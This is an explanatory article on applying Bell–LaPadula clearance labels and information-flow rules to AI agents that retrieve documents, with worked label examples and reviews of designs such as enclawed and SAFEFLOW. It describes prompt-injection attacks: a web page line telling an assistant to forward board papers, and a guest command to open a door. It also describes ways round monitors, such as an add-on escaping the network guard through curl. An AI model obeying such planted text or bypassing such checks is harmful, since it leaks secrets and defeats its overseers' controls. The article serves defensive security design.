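# Bell–LaPadula security labels for AI agents that retrieve documents

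## The Bell–LaPadula rules and how a retrieval-augmented agent works

The Bell–LaPadula model is a set of rules for keeping secrets on a shared computer. Every document has a label showing how sensitive it is, every user has a clearance, and the computer compares the two each time a program reads or writes. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the rules in the early 1970s at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. Designers of military operating systems, mail gateways and intelligence workstations built on them through the 1980s and 1990s.

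The rules are now also used for AI assistants. A company can let a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece) search its files, call software tools and send messages on an employee's behalf. Such an assistant reads documents at several levels of sensitivity and writes to places that different people can see, which is close to the problem Bell and LaPadula worked on. The new difficulty is that a language model blends all the text it is given into one output, and nobody can trace a sentence of the answer with certainty to one document and its label.

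### The problem of 1973

Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* recounts that some sites still bought separate computers for their most highly classified work, despite the cost, to avoid risking a leak. The alternative was "multilevel" operation, which *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* describes as letting a machine hold information too highly classified for some of its users.

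File permissions could usually keep one user's programs away from another's, but they could not stop a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful openly and something else in secret. *Security Policies*, a survey by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes the attack. A person with no clearance writes such a program and leaves it where an administrator with a Secret clearance will run it. The program runs with the administrator's rights, so it can open secret files, and it copies them into an unclassified file that its author collects later. No one has opened a file marked above their clearance. An ordinary bug can have the same effect without an attacker.

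In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) limited the problem to certifying that no compromise occurs within the computer itself. They wanted a proof, and wrote that anyone who models a secure system must insist on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". This standard is hard to apply to a language model, because engineers mostly estimate how often a model behaves well by running it many times.

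The active elements in their scheme are subjects, meaning programs in execution, which stand in for the users who start them. The passive elements are objects: files, other data, and programs at rest. A label has two parts. One is a level from an ordered list, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The other is a set of categories, which record need-to-know, for instance by project. The usual notation puts the categories in braces after the level, as in Secret {Crypto}. One label dominates another when it is at least as high and at least as broad:

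A dominates B if and only if level(A) ≥ level(B) and categories(A) ⊇ categories(B).

Both conditions have to hold. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an official with a Top Secret clearance and no categories, who may not read a document marked Secret {Crypto} even though its level is lower. Neither Top Secret {} nor Secret {Crypto} dominates the other, so dominance is only a partial order.

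### No read up, no write down

The simple security property, known as "no read up", lets a subject read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. Bell and LaPadula described the computer at any moment by a state, which lists all the labels and the accesses that subjects currently hold. They called a state secure if every access on the list passes the dominance test. They proved by induction that if a machine starts in a secure state, keeps its labels fixed, and adds only accesses that pass the test, every state it reaches is secure.

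The theorem covers only reading, so it does not rule out the Trojan horse. Bell and LaPadula noted in their closing pages that a program able to append to a file might append material more sensitive than the file's label. In their second volume, they added the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down", to prevent this. It lets a subject write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's. Writing upward is allowed, so a Confidential program may add lines to a Secret file that it cannot read.

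Bell (1974), in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, set out the reasoning behind the *-property. Suppose a program has a sensitive file open for reading and a less sensitive one open for writing. It might copy material from the first into the second. If it did, the second file's label would no longer match its true sensitivity, and the system would lose control of the situation. The system must therefore refuse this combination of accesses, even if the program has not copied anything.

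If the *-property were checked against a user's clearance, no program a general ran could write an unclassified memo. Bell's 1974 refinement avoids this by giving each subject a current level, which can be anywhere at or below its clearance. A subject may read objects that its current level dominates and append to objects that dominate its current level. Ordinary write access in Bell's scheme also lets the program see the contents, so the object's label must equal the subject's current level. A subject may change its current level if the new level does not exceed its clearance and every access it holds at that moment would still be allowed. Part of the appeal was speed, since one comparison against the current level replaced a check against every open file.

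The proofs also depend on labels staying fixed, a condition called tranquility. Bell and LaPadula's first report contains a revised theorem under which clearances may rise and classifications may fall and the system still counts as secure. The mathematics is sound, because lowering a file's label never makes a legal access illegal, but the result is alarming for security. John McLean illustrated this with an imaginary computer named System Z, where a user can ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. Users with low clearances can then read whatever they like, yet every state passes the model's security test. In Anderson and colleagues' account, Bell replied that changing labels was not a valid operation in the model, and McLean answered that the model did not say this explicitly. McLean (1987) describes the tranquility principle, which some defenders took to be implicit, as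 a ban on changing the level of an active object. The designers of Multics, the time-sharing system that Bell had in mind, included a version in *Multics Security Model*, under which a label, once set, changes only by special privilege or when the object is returned to the system. Anderson and colleagues distinguish strong tranquility, under which labels never change while the system runs, from weak tranquility, under which they may change but never in a way that violates the policy. Declassification, the deliberate and authorised lowering of a label, has to be treated as an exception.

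A component called the reference monitor must make all these checks, and programs must not be able to bypass it. Anderson and colleagues trace the idea to a government study by James Anderson, who wanted a part of the operating system that mediates access decisions and is small enough to analyse and test completely. Bell and LaPadula's theorem likewise applies only if the system guarantees that nobody can violate the rule.

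### Joins and flows

A program that reads two files and writes a third needs a label for the result. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the general theory. Her security classes form a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that dominates both. When labels consist of a level and a set of categories, the join is the higher level and the union of the category sets. Denning also proved that a set of sources may each flow into a destination exactly when their join may, so a system can check the join once instead of checking every source.

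Denning studied the flow of information rather than access to it, and distinguished explicit flow from implicit flow. In an explicit flow, a program copies data, or something it has computed from the data, into an output. An implicit flow is harder to see. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at some value other than zero. Anyone who looks at b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if the program assigned nothing because a was not zero. An AI agent would create an implicit flow if it read a confidential memo and then booked a meeting room only if the memo mentioned a deal. The booking would reveal that the memo mentioned a deal, even though it contained none of the memo's text. Denning excluded covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody meant them for communication, such as a process's effect on the machine's load.

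The MITRE rules avoid the detailed code analysis needed to check every implicit flow inside a program. They let a process p read a only if a's label flows to p's, and write b only if p's label flows to b's, so any flow from a to b through p is one the labels already permit. Denning concluded that such access checks cover both explicit and implicit flows. The checks don't require anyone to understand the program, which is a large advantage when the program is a neural network with billions of parameters. The drawback is that they treat every output as if it contained every input.

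Under the high-water mark rule, a process starts with a low label that rises to the join of the labels on everything it reads. The ADEPT-50 system for IBM mainframes used a version of this rule in 1967–68, before Bell and LaPadula. Anderson and colleagues describe a process that has read files marked Secret and Crypto, and then opens one marked Top Secret Daffodil. Everything it creates afterward carries the label Top Secret Crypto Daffodil, and it can no longer write to its own temporary files at the old label. This steady rise is called label creep. Denning found that when a file's label rises, the file can disappear from the view of a user who could see it before, and the disappearance is itself a signal. By her reading, ADEPT-50 was also insecure because a process with a Top Secret clearance could write into an existing file of a lower class, whatever the process had read.

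Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, came at the matter from the output side. Their property, noninterference, takes the full history of commands that all users have typed, strikes out those of one group, and compares what some other user sees:

output to u after w = output to u after (w without the commands of group G), for every history w.

If the two are always equal, G does not interfere with u. For an assistant, G could be the staff who file merger documents and u a reader of the personnel department's chat channel. The reader must then see the same replies when the assistant is run again without anything G ever filed. Any difference counts as interference, however it arose. Goguen and Meseguer wrote for deterministic machines, so for a language model that picks its words partly at random, one would have to compare the probabilities of replies. They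 left out what a user can infer by combining information the user is entitled to have.

The Bell–LaPadula rules protect secrecy. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed them to protect integrity, the degree to which people can trust data. Under his strict policy, a subject may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and may write only to objects no more trustworthy than itself, so that bad data cannot contaminate good data. He also described a low-water-mark variant, in which reading less trustworthy data lowers a subject's integrity level to that of the data. Integrity labels are independent of confidentiality labels. For example, an anonymous tip can be labeled Secret even if it is unreliable.

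Most companies use lists of who may open each file instead of levels and categories, and those lists also form a lattice. A document's reader set is the set of people who may read it. A smaller reader set is a stricter label, so label A dominates label B when A's readers are a subset of B's. The join of several labels is the intersection of their reader sets, since only someone entitled to every source may see material that mixes them. Denning's second example of a lattice, the subsets of a fixed set with union as the join, is the same structure with the order reversed. The two kinds of label are consistent, because the people cleared for the join of several documents' levels and categories are exactly the people cleared for all of those documents.

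### The agent, step by step

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers and can act through tools. Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program reads the company's documents, cuts them into passages, and computes an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It stores the passages and embeddings in an index. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the indexer is a subject that reads everything, and the index is an object it writes. The *-property then requires a label for the index that dominates the label of every document in it, so most of the staff would not be cleared to read it. The usual solution is to keep a separate label on each entry and rely on the search software to enforce it. Bell encountered a similar problem in 1974 with Multics directories. A file's name may itself be secret, and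 the name appears in the directory, so the directory needs a label too.

When a question arrives, the search software computes an embedding for it and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest. The software around the language model then assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes: standing instructions, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, and later the results of tools. Adding a passage to the context is the read that matters for the Bell–LaPadula rules, because the passage can affect the model's answer only once it is there, and it can then affect any word.

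The subject is the running agent, which consists of the language model and the loop of ordinary code that supplies its input, acting for the user who made the request. The model produces text from its whole context at once. Sometimes that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, which the surrounding code carries out. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, and in most agents it is the same language model. A call that fetches a file is a read, and its result joins the context. A call that sends an email, edits a record or posts a message is a write. Many calls are both. For example, a web search brings text in, but it also sends somebody else's server a query that the model composed from its context. The agent's reply is also a write, to whoever can see the conversation.

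The reference monitor therefore belongs in the ordinary code that fills the context and carries out the tool calls, where it can compare labels and refuse a passage or a message. An instruction telling the language model to be careful cannot serve as the monitor, because the text the model reads can change what the model does. Prompt injection is text in retrieved data that a model treats as instructions. For example, a supplier's web page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the latest board papers to an outside address, and an agent that fetches the page for an innocent reason may comply. The Trojan horse of the 1970s required a person with a clearance to run a stranger's program, whereas an agent need only retrieve a stranger's paragraph. Biba's rules apply to the cause, which is that untrusted data has steered a trusted action. The *-property limits the damage, because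 the board papers cannot go to an address whose label does not dominate theirs.

### A worked example

An example company has three levels (Internal, Confidential and Secret, from lowest to highest) and two categories (Merger and HR). An employee, Ana, has the clearance Secret {Merger, HR}. She asks the assistant when this year's pay rises take effect and tells it to post the answer in a chat channel with the clearance Confidential {HR}. The search returns three documents: a staff handbook marked Internal {}, a pay review marked Confidential {HR}, and a memo marked Secret {Merger}, which came up because it discusses pay at the merged company. Ana's question and the standing instructions count as Internal {}.

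The reads require Ana's clearance to dominate each document's label, and the write requires the channel's clearance to dominate the label of whatever is written to it.

| Check | Levels | Categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana reads the handbook | Secret ≥ Internal | {Merger, HR} ⊇ {} | Pass |
| Ana reads the pay review | Secret ≥ Confidential | {Merger, HR} ⊇ {HR} | Pass |
| Ana reads the memo | Secret ≥ Secret | {Merger, HR} ⊇ {Merger} | Pass |
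| Channel receives handbook text | Confidential ≥ Internal | {HR} ⊇ {} | Pass |
| Channel receives pay review text | Confidential ≥ Confidential | {HR} ⊇ {HR} | Pass |
| Channel receives memo text | Confidential < Secret | {HR} lacks Merger | Fail |
| Channel receives text with the context label | Confidential < Secret | {HR} lacks Merger | Fail |

The context label in the last row is the join of the labels of everything in the context. The handbook and pay review together give Confidential {HR}. Adding the memo raises the level to Secret and adds Merger, so the result is Secret {Merger, HR}. None of the three documents carries that label. The memo has a higher level than the pay review but lacks HR, and the pay review lacks Merger, so neither dominates the other and their join must dominate both. The context label equals Ana's clearance, so the assistant may show her the answer privately,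 but it may not post it in the channel. Without the memo, the context label would be Confidential {HR} and the assistant could post the answer there.

The outcome depends on how the agent's level is set. If the agent runs at a fixed current level of Secret {Merger, HR}, it can read all three documents but can never post to the channel, even harmless messages. If it is fixed at Confidential {HR}, the monitor denies it the memo, so it answers from the other two documents and can post freely. Under a high-water mark, whether the agent can post depends on what it has already read. It starts at Internal {}, stays there after reading the handbook, and rises to Confidential {HR} after reading the pay review. It can still post at that point, but not after the memo enters its context.

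Bell's rule for changing the current level depends only on the accesses a subject holds at that moment, so a program that has closed a secret file may lower its level again. But after an agent closes a secret memo, the memo's text is still in the language model's context and still affects what the model writes. The context therefore has to count as an object in its own right, which the agent holds open for as long as the text is there.

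Reader sets give the same answers. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben has the clearance Confidential {HR} and her colleague Dev has Secret {Merger}. All three may read the handbook, but only Ana and Ben may read the pay review, and only Ana and Dev may read the memo. The intersection of these three reader sets is Ana alone. The channel's members are Ana and Ben, so the post fails because Ben is not in the intersection. Without the memo, the intersection is Ana and Ben, and the post succeeds.

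Suppose the assistant's draft reads, "The rises take effect on 1 April, though the date may change." The date is in the pay review, which everyone in the channel is allowed to see. Neither Ben nor the reference monitor can determine whether "though the date may change" comes from the memo's warning that the merger may delay the rises, or is just the kind of caution that language models often add.

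Bell and LaPadula would refuse the post. Bell described the earlier version of the *-property as assuming that "no subject could be trusted not to mix classified information". His 1974 revision exempts trusted subjects from the *-property, but only after someone has demonstrated that the program will not mix information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Goguen and Meseguer thought even this unnecessarily dangerous and preferred to state exactly what each such program may do. A demonstration is feasible for a short program that strips the headers from a file, but nobody has a comparable one for a language model, and prompt injection is a standing reason to doubt that it would hold. An agent is therefore an untrusted program in the 1973 sense, and the rules must assume that anything it has read may be in anything it writes. They block a correct, harmless sentence about 1 April because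 the agent has read a memo, even though the sentence may not draw on that memo.

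## Assistants built directly on clearance levels: enclawed and SAFEFLOW

The most direct way to apply Bell–LaPadula to an assistant is to label the documents, give the assistant or its user a clearance, and compare the two. Özgür and Uygun (2024) proposed an early design for language models in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*. They wanted to stop a NATO assistant from reproducing a Secret document for a user with only Confidential clearance. Every user has one clearance, every document has one classification, and the search returns only documents that the user's clearance and job roles allow. Because a model can also memorise documents during training, they proposed a separate expert network for each role at each level. Four roles and five levels (NATO's four classifications plus "not classified") make 20 networks, and the program that routes questions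 skips any network the user has no right to consult. They reported no experiments. Their design includes Bell–LaPadula's rule for reading but not its rule for writing, so it doesn't limit where the assistant may send an answer.

### The labels and rules of enclawed

enclawed, which dates from 2026, has both rules. It is a fork, or modified copy, of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to its owner's chat apps, files and tools. Alfredo Metere, a consultant who distributes enclawed through his own company, is the sole author of the preprints that describe it. He intends it for hospitals, banks, defence contractors and government offices. In its strict mode it uses only language models on the organisation's own machines and blocks cloud services. In its default mode it mostly logs and warns.

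A label in enclawed has a numeric rank, a set of compartments (which Bell and LaPadula call categories), and a set of releasability caveats that specify which outside groups may receive the material. The published rule compares two labels by applying the ordinary dominance test to their ranks and compartments. Reading and writing follow the two Bell–LaPadula properties.

Pkg Stats' *enclawed*, a listing of the software package, describes a short demonstration in which a subject with Secret clearance reads a Secret object, then fails to read a Top Secret one or write to a Public one.

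The dominance test ignores releasability caveats. Suppose two documents are Secret with no compartments, one releasable only to Britain and the other to Britain and France. Under the test, their labels dominate each other, and a French officer with a Secret clearance may read both. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, does use the caveats when combining labels. The combined label joins the ranks and compartments as usual and keeps only the caveats that the original labels share. A summary of the two documents is therefore correctly marked as releasable only to Britain, but the dominance test would still let the French officer read it.

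The missing test for caveats has to differ from the one for compartments. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* explains that a user needs every ordinary marking on a resource, but only has to belong to one of the groups in a releasability marking. When information flows from one document to another, the destination's list of groups should therefore be a subset of the source's. Even the join, which intersects the two documents' caveats, works only if every caveat names a permitted audience. A sample configuration for enclawed lists two caveats, NDA and EYES_ONLY, and the second looks like a restriction. If the assistant merges an eyes-only memo with an unmarked one, the intersection is empty and the merged text loses the EYES_ONLY marking.

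Organisations can define their own ranks or choose one of five presets. The US government preset runs from Unclassified to Top Secret//SCI. The health preset rises from Public through Internal, protected health information and sensitive health information to embargoed research. The finance preset puts market-moving inside information above Confidential, and privileged legal advice above that. The same comparison code works for all of them, but some presets rank different kinds of information against each other. In the health preset, embargoed research ranks above all patient data, so the rank test would let a scientist cleared for that research open a psychiatric file. Compartments can prevent this if the hospital defines them and puts them on every file.

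Metere prefers Bell–LaPadula to the alternatives because the organisations he has in mind mostly fear disclosure, and because it requires only two comparisons, one of numbers and one of sets, which are easy to verify. The host software makes the comparisons, so add-on modules cannot override them. Role-based control grants permissions by job and, in his view, does not account for how sensitive the data is. Attribute-based control evaluates expressions about the user, the data and the circumstances. He finds it more expressive but harder to verify and at risk of policy drift, so he limits it to the compartments and caveats. He leaves Biba's integrity rules for later because they do not restrict disclosure.

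This reasoning suits a filing system better than an agent, because a Secret agent may read a Public web page, and a prompt injection on that page passes every confidentiality check. Without integrity labels, enclawed has to rely on other defences, including a filter that removes invisible characters and neutralises fake role markers, a list of permitted network addresses, and human approval for irreversible actions. Metere also restricts skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. A skill's label may not exceed the operator's clearance or the highest level its signer may approve. Even a skill that passes both checks counts as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour.

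### What the 356 tests cover

The software comes with 261 unit tests and 95 adversarial ones, and it passes them all. Thirteen of the unit tests cover comparing labels, reading and writing them as text, and preventing other code from altering them. Another 82 check that the software matches its published description, for instance that each blocked cloud module stays blocked. The adversarial tests try to forge signatures, tamper with the audit log, reach forbidden network addresses and hide secrets from the output scanner.

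The tests exposed a mistake that left a label's compartments editable after the software had supposedly frozen the label, so other code could have added a compartment to a clearance. They also caught a parser that could promote Top Secret to Top Secret//SCI by itself. But the suite runs in about a second and exercises ordinary code without a language model. It can show that the code compares two labels correctly, but not that a model's answer has the right label, that staff labelled the documents correctly, or that the assistant remains useful once the rules are on.

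In another experiment, Metere had language models from ten families write 9,724 requests, about half of them adversarial. The experiment tested a check that each change the agent makes matches an approved entry in the log. An unprotected version of the assistant blocked none of the adversarial requests, while the open-source enclawed caught 76.3% with no false alarms. Metere attributes the misses to requests in which the attacking model failed to produce a real attack. He acknowledges that the check cannot detect an agent that reads data and passes it out through a covert channel, because such an agent changes nothing the check examines.

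enclawed's output scanner looks for patterns such as classification banners, access keys for cloud services and card numbers, so it misses a secret that the model has paraphrased. The network guard has a more basic weakness. It runs inside the same JavaScript process as the code it polices, and an add-on that starts a separate program, such as the download tool curl, escapes it. A reference monitor that programs can bypass does not meet the 1970s definition. Metere tells organisations to add controls in the operating system, which is where Bell and LaPadula's successors put them.

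He also calls the join rule "correct but blunt". His open problems include how to prove that an output depends only on inputs with low labels. With such a proof, Ana's assistant could have posted its harmless sentence about 1 April.

### SAFEFLOW: one number for secrecy and trust

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) state the same two rules in *SAFEFLOW*, with levels and categories, then simplify them because they feared that full labels would slow an agent down and make it stop too often to ask for help. SAFEFLOW gives each party (the user, the model that makes decisions, and the outside environment) a single number, and information takes the number of the party it came from. A lower number means more sensitive and more trusted. A receiver may read and act on information that has the same number. It may read but not act on information with a higher number, and it cannot see information with a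 lower number.

The last rule is a form of "no read up", and the one before it serves part of the purpose of Biba's integrity rules. Using one number for both causes problems because secrecy and trustworthiness vary independently. A company's published price list is reliable and public, but a low number would hide it from customers and a high number would prevent the agent from acting on it. An anonymous tip may be secret and false, but a number low enough to keep it secret would also make the agent treat it as trustworthy. SAFEFLOW also has no categories, so it cannot keep merger papers from personnel staff at the same level.

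A second language model, the verifier, can change any of these numbers. Before it lowers the number on a piece of information so that a more trusted party can act on it, it checks that the content is harmless, relevant to the task and free of sensitive personal data, and that the log shows where the content came from. Before it releases information to a less trusted party, it must also cut the content to the minimum that party needs.

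Parties can earn a better number through good behaviour. The system keeps a trust score for each party:

score = α / (α + β).

Both α and β start at 1. Each clean operation adds to α and each violation adds to β, with more weight for sensitive information. The score covers the last 100 operations, and the verifier may promote a party whose score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If every operation has a weight of one, 49 clean operations in a row are enough, since 50/51 is about 0.9804. A leak that nobody notices counts as a clean operation. SAFEFLOW can therefore raise a clearance on statistical evidence, which falls short of the certainty Bell and LaPadula wanted.

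Li and colleagues tested ten models that read both images and text on 332 scenarios containing traps, such as a shopping page with a pop-up that offers 90% off in return for the user's social security number. They report that the models took unsafe actions in 56% to 79% of the scenarios without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. The rate of correct completions rose from 5–31% to 92–99%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the harm scores of all 14 models tested fell to zero.

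The flow rules probably contributed little to these results. In the trap experiments, the user and the environment started at 3, the deciding model at 2 and the verifier at 0. A user's request therefore arrives with the number 3, and the model may read it but not act on it. The model's replies and tool calls carry the number 2, which hides them from both the user and the environment. Every message in either direction has to wait for the verifier, so the experiment largely measures how well the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges content. The AgentHarm result also suggests that the flow rules contributed little, since comparing two numbers cannot show that a request is harmful. The published comparisons test each model alone against the same model with all of SAFEFLOW, so the labels' contribution is unknown. They also don't test the case Bell and LaPadula cared about, in which an agent reads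 a secret file and then writes to someone with a lower clearance.

### Whose clearance the agent should carry

enclawed assumes a single user who holds the organisation's highest clearance. Nothing outranks such a user, so the reading rule never refuses them anything and only the writing rule has work to do. The software does not identify users either, and the organisation has to attach a clearance to each session itself. Once several people share an assistant, someone has to decide whose clearance that is.

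The agent could have its own clearance, use the asker's, or be limited to what everyone who will see the reply may read. The worked example shows the difference. Ana has the clearance Secret {Merger, HR}, Ben has Confidential {HR} and Dev has Secret {Merger}. The search finds the handbook (Internal {}), the pay review (Confidential {HR}) and the merger memo (Secret {Merger}). An agent with its own clearance needs Secret {Merger, HR} to serve Ana fully. The table assumes that the agent reads every document it is allowed to, and that the monitor then checks the context label against each reader's clearance.

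| Who asks, and where | Agent's own clearance | Asker's clearance | Limited to what asker and all readers may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, privately | Reads all three; reply allowed | Reads all three; reply allowed | Reads all three; reply allowed |
| Ben, privately | Reads all three; reply refused | Reads handbook and pay review; reply allowed | Reads handbook and pay review; reply allowed |
| Ana, in a channel with Ben | Reads all three; reply refused | Reads all three; reply refused | Reads handbook and pay review; reply allowed |
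| Ana, in a channel with Ben and Dev | Reads all three; reply refused | Reads all three; reply refused | Reads handbook only; reply allowed |

Without the check on writing, every refusal in the table could become a leak. An agent with its own high clearance would read the merger memo for Ben and could tell him its contents. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. The check on writing keeps the memo's contents from Ben, but it also leaves him without an answer, even though the pay review would have answered his question.

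Using the asker's clearance works for Ben's private question but fails in a group chat. Auth0, which sells login software, warns that a personal assistant in a group chat might share its owner's calendar or notes with everyone there. If Ana's question brings the memo into the context and Ben asks the next question in the same conversation, checking Ben's clearance when he searches does not remove the memo. The same problem arises when an assistant saves notes from one person's session and consults them in another's.

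An assistant can also act on other people's text with the asker's authority. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a home assistant that serves an owner and guests. The attack combines the owner's request to read the guests' messages with a guest's command to open the front door. It remained highly feasible even against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist prompt injection.

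OpenClaw does not promise to keep users apart. According to its security guidance, if several people can message one agent that has tools, each of them can get it to act with the same permissions. The guidance recommends that people who do not trust one another run separate gateways (the program that connects the model to chats and tools) with separate credentials. This resembles the old practice of buying a separate computer for each level of secrecy.

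The last column of the table needs a more exact rule than "the clearance of the least-cleared reader", because there may be no such person. Ben and Dev each have something the other lacks. The rule has to use the meet of their clearances, which is the lower of the two levels together with only the categories they share. For Ben and Dev that is Confidential {}, a clearance neither of them holds. The agent's current level is then:

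current level = agent's ceiling ∧ asker's clearance ∧ clearance of every reader,

where ∧ stands for the meet. If the agent starts with an empty context and reads only what this level dominates, the level also dominates the join of everything it has read. Each reader's clearance dominates the level in turn, so the reply always passes the check on writing.

The formula should include the asker's clearance even when someone else receives the result. Suppose Ben tells the assistant to send Dev a summary of the merger memo, and to book a room if the memo names a certain company. Dev is cleared to read the summary, but Ben, who is not cleared to read the memo, could learn from the booking whether it names the company. The agent's own clearance is still useful as a ceiling. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives the whole context and is in effect another reader, so an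 organisation that does not trust the supplier with Secret papers can set the ceiling below Secret.

This rule gives the safest answers, but they are often the least informative. In the channel with Ben and Dev, Ana cannot learn the date of the pay rises, which she is entitled to know, because Dev lacks the HR category. If the assistant mentions the omission, everyone in the channel learns that it is withholding something, but otherwise Ana may think the answer is complete. The software must also identify the audience before it searches, but an agent often finds out whom to email from a document it has just read.

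Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that simply allowing or denying access is too crude for agents. They propose that the system redact, summarise or paraphrase the material to suit each audience. Ana's channel could then get the date without any mention of the merger. But the program that writes the redacted version has read the memo, so under the *-property its output keeps the memo's label until someone with the authority to lower it does so.

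The audience can also change after the assistant has replied. If Dev joins Ana and Ben's channel a day later, he can scroll back to an answer drawn from the pay review. The channel therefore needs its own fixed label, in this case Confidential {HR}, and whoever admits new members has to check their clearances against it.

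## Filtering documents by clearance before or after the search

The "no read up" rule determines which documents may enter the context, but a search program ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of their labels, so engineers have to add the check. They can keep a separate index for each label, filter a shared index before ranking (pre-filtering), or search everything and then check permissions on the results (post-filtering). All three methods keep forbidden passages from the language model if the labels are right and the check runs every time. They differ in how much permitted material they lose and how much software handles the forbidden text.

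*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes deployments that check a user's identity and role only before the search starts and turn away anyone unauthorised. This stops outsiders from searching the index, but it does not limit each employee to their own documents.

### One question, three searches

Suppose Ben, whose clearance is Confidential {HR}, privately asks the assistant when this year's pay rises take effect. The assistant searches for the five best passages to give the model. The table lists the 11 closest matches in the whole index. It shows which of them reach the model if the software fetches five and then drops any Ben may not read, and which reach it if the software removes everything he may not read before ranking.

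| Place | Passage | Label | Fetch five, then check | Check, then rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merger memo, pay section | Secret {Merger} | Dropped | Never ranked |
| 2 | Merger memo, timing section | Secret {Merger} | Dropped | Never ranked |
| 3 | Merged company's pay plan | Secret {Merger, HR} | Dropped | Never ranked |
| 4 | Pay review, summary | Confidential {HR} | Reaches model | Reaches model |
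| 5 | Board paper on merger costs | Secret {Merger} | Dropped | Never ranked |
| 6 | Merged company's pay plan, annex | Secret {Merger, HR} | Not fetched | Never ranked |
| 7 | Pay review, timetable | Confidential {HR} | Not fetched | Reaches model |
| 8 | Handbook, pay | Internal {} | Not fetched | Reaches model |
| 9 | Board paper, annex | Secret {Merger} | Not fetched | Never ranked |
| 10 | Last year's pay review | Confidential {HR} | Not fetched | Reaches model |
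| 11 | Handbook, payslips | Internal {} | Not fetched | Reaches model |

Filtering after the search leaves one passage, the summary of the pay review. The date is in the timetable, which ranked seventh, so the assistant tells Ben it cannot find the date, even though he is entitled to know it. The documentation of OpenFGA, a permissions system, gives a smaller example of the same loss, in which filtering cuts three search results to one.

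If each label has its own index, Ben gets the same five passages as with the early filter. Three levels and two categories make 12 possible labels, and Ben's clearance dominates four of them: Internal {}, Internal {HR}, Confidential {} and Confidential {HR}. The software searches those four indexes and merges the results. An auditor can verify this arrangement easily, because Ben's search never opens the other eight. But each new category doubles the number of labels, so ten categories would make 3,072. Building one complete index for each clearance avoids the merging but requires copying the handbook into every index.

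Software that filters after the search can compensate by fetching more passages. If Ben may read a share p of the matching passages and the software fetches n, about n × p survive, so it must fetch roughly k / p to keep k. Someone who may read 5% of the matches keeps, on average, one passage from a fetch of 20. If the readable passages are scattered at random, that person gets nothing in 36% of searches, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. Real permissions cluster by subject, which makes the problem worse. When a question touches on the merger, nearly all the best matches are merger papers, so those questions need the largest fetches. The software can keep fetching until it has five readable passages, but Ben can guess from the delay, as he can from a short list, that something is being withheld.

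Early filtering can also make the search slower or cause it to miss readable passages. Many vector indexes are approximate. They link each passage to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards passages similar to the question instead of comparing the question with every passage. If the search can't pass through forbidden passages, it may stop before it reaches the readable ones. If it can, it may visit hundreds of passages for each one it keeps. Most vector databases offer such filters anyway, and Özgür and Uygun relied on them for the version of their NATO design that works with commercial models such as ChatGPT.

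### A memory labelled by who was present

Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, compared these arrangements on a personal agent that talks to its owner and to other people and keeps one long-term memory of it all. The label on each remembered item is a reader set that nobody has to write by hand. It consists of the people who were present when the agent recorded the item, as identified by the email, chat or text-messaging service that carried the conversation. The rule for reading is:

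admit item m to conversation C if and only if viewers(C) ⊆ A, for some audience A authorised for m.

If Ana owns the agent and Ben mentions a fact in a group with her and Dev, the fact's audience is {Ana, Ben, Dev}, and the agent may use it later when talking to Ben alone. If Dev tells the agent a fact with only Ana present, the audience is {Ana, Dev}, and the agent may not use it in any conversation that includes Ben. Only Ana can draw on everything. This is the rule that limits an agent to what every reader may see, expressed in terms of reader sets.

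In Liu's design, an agent that cannot establish who is present reads only public items and records no new ones. An item's audience widens only through a grant, an authenticated decision that adds one exact set of people to one item. The software never merges grants. If an item has the audience {Ana, Ben} and a grant for {Ana, Dev}, the agent may use it with Ana and Ben or with Ana and Dev, but not with all three present, because neither set contains all three. A summary that cannot be split by source gets the intersection of its sources' audiences (their join) and does not inherit their grants.

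For the main test, Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Each came with questions whose answers lay in items that the current audience could see, with up to eight similar facts about other people as distractors. Liu built two versions of the design, one on a flat store and one on a graph of relationships, and both check permissions before ranking. Liu compared them with a search with no permission check, a separate memory for each session, a late filter that fetched 20 items and then dropped the forbidden ones, and lists of what each person may see, which the software intersects for the people present. Recall@5 is the share of the relevant, permitted evidence found among the first five items. The recall figures are for six questions per history with all eight distractors present.

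| Method | Contexts containing a forbidden item | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before ranking (two versions) | 0 of 200,000 | 0.972 |
| Late filter on 20 items | 0 of 60,000 | 0.972 |
| Intersected lists for each person | 0 of 60,000 | 0.972 |
| Separate memory for each session | 0 of 60,000 | 0.740 |
| No permission check | 82,266 of 100,000 | 0.674 |

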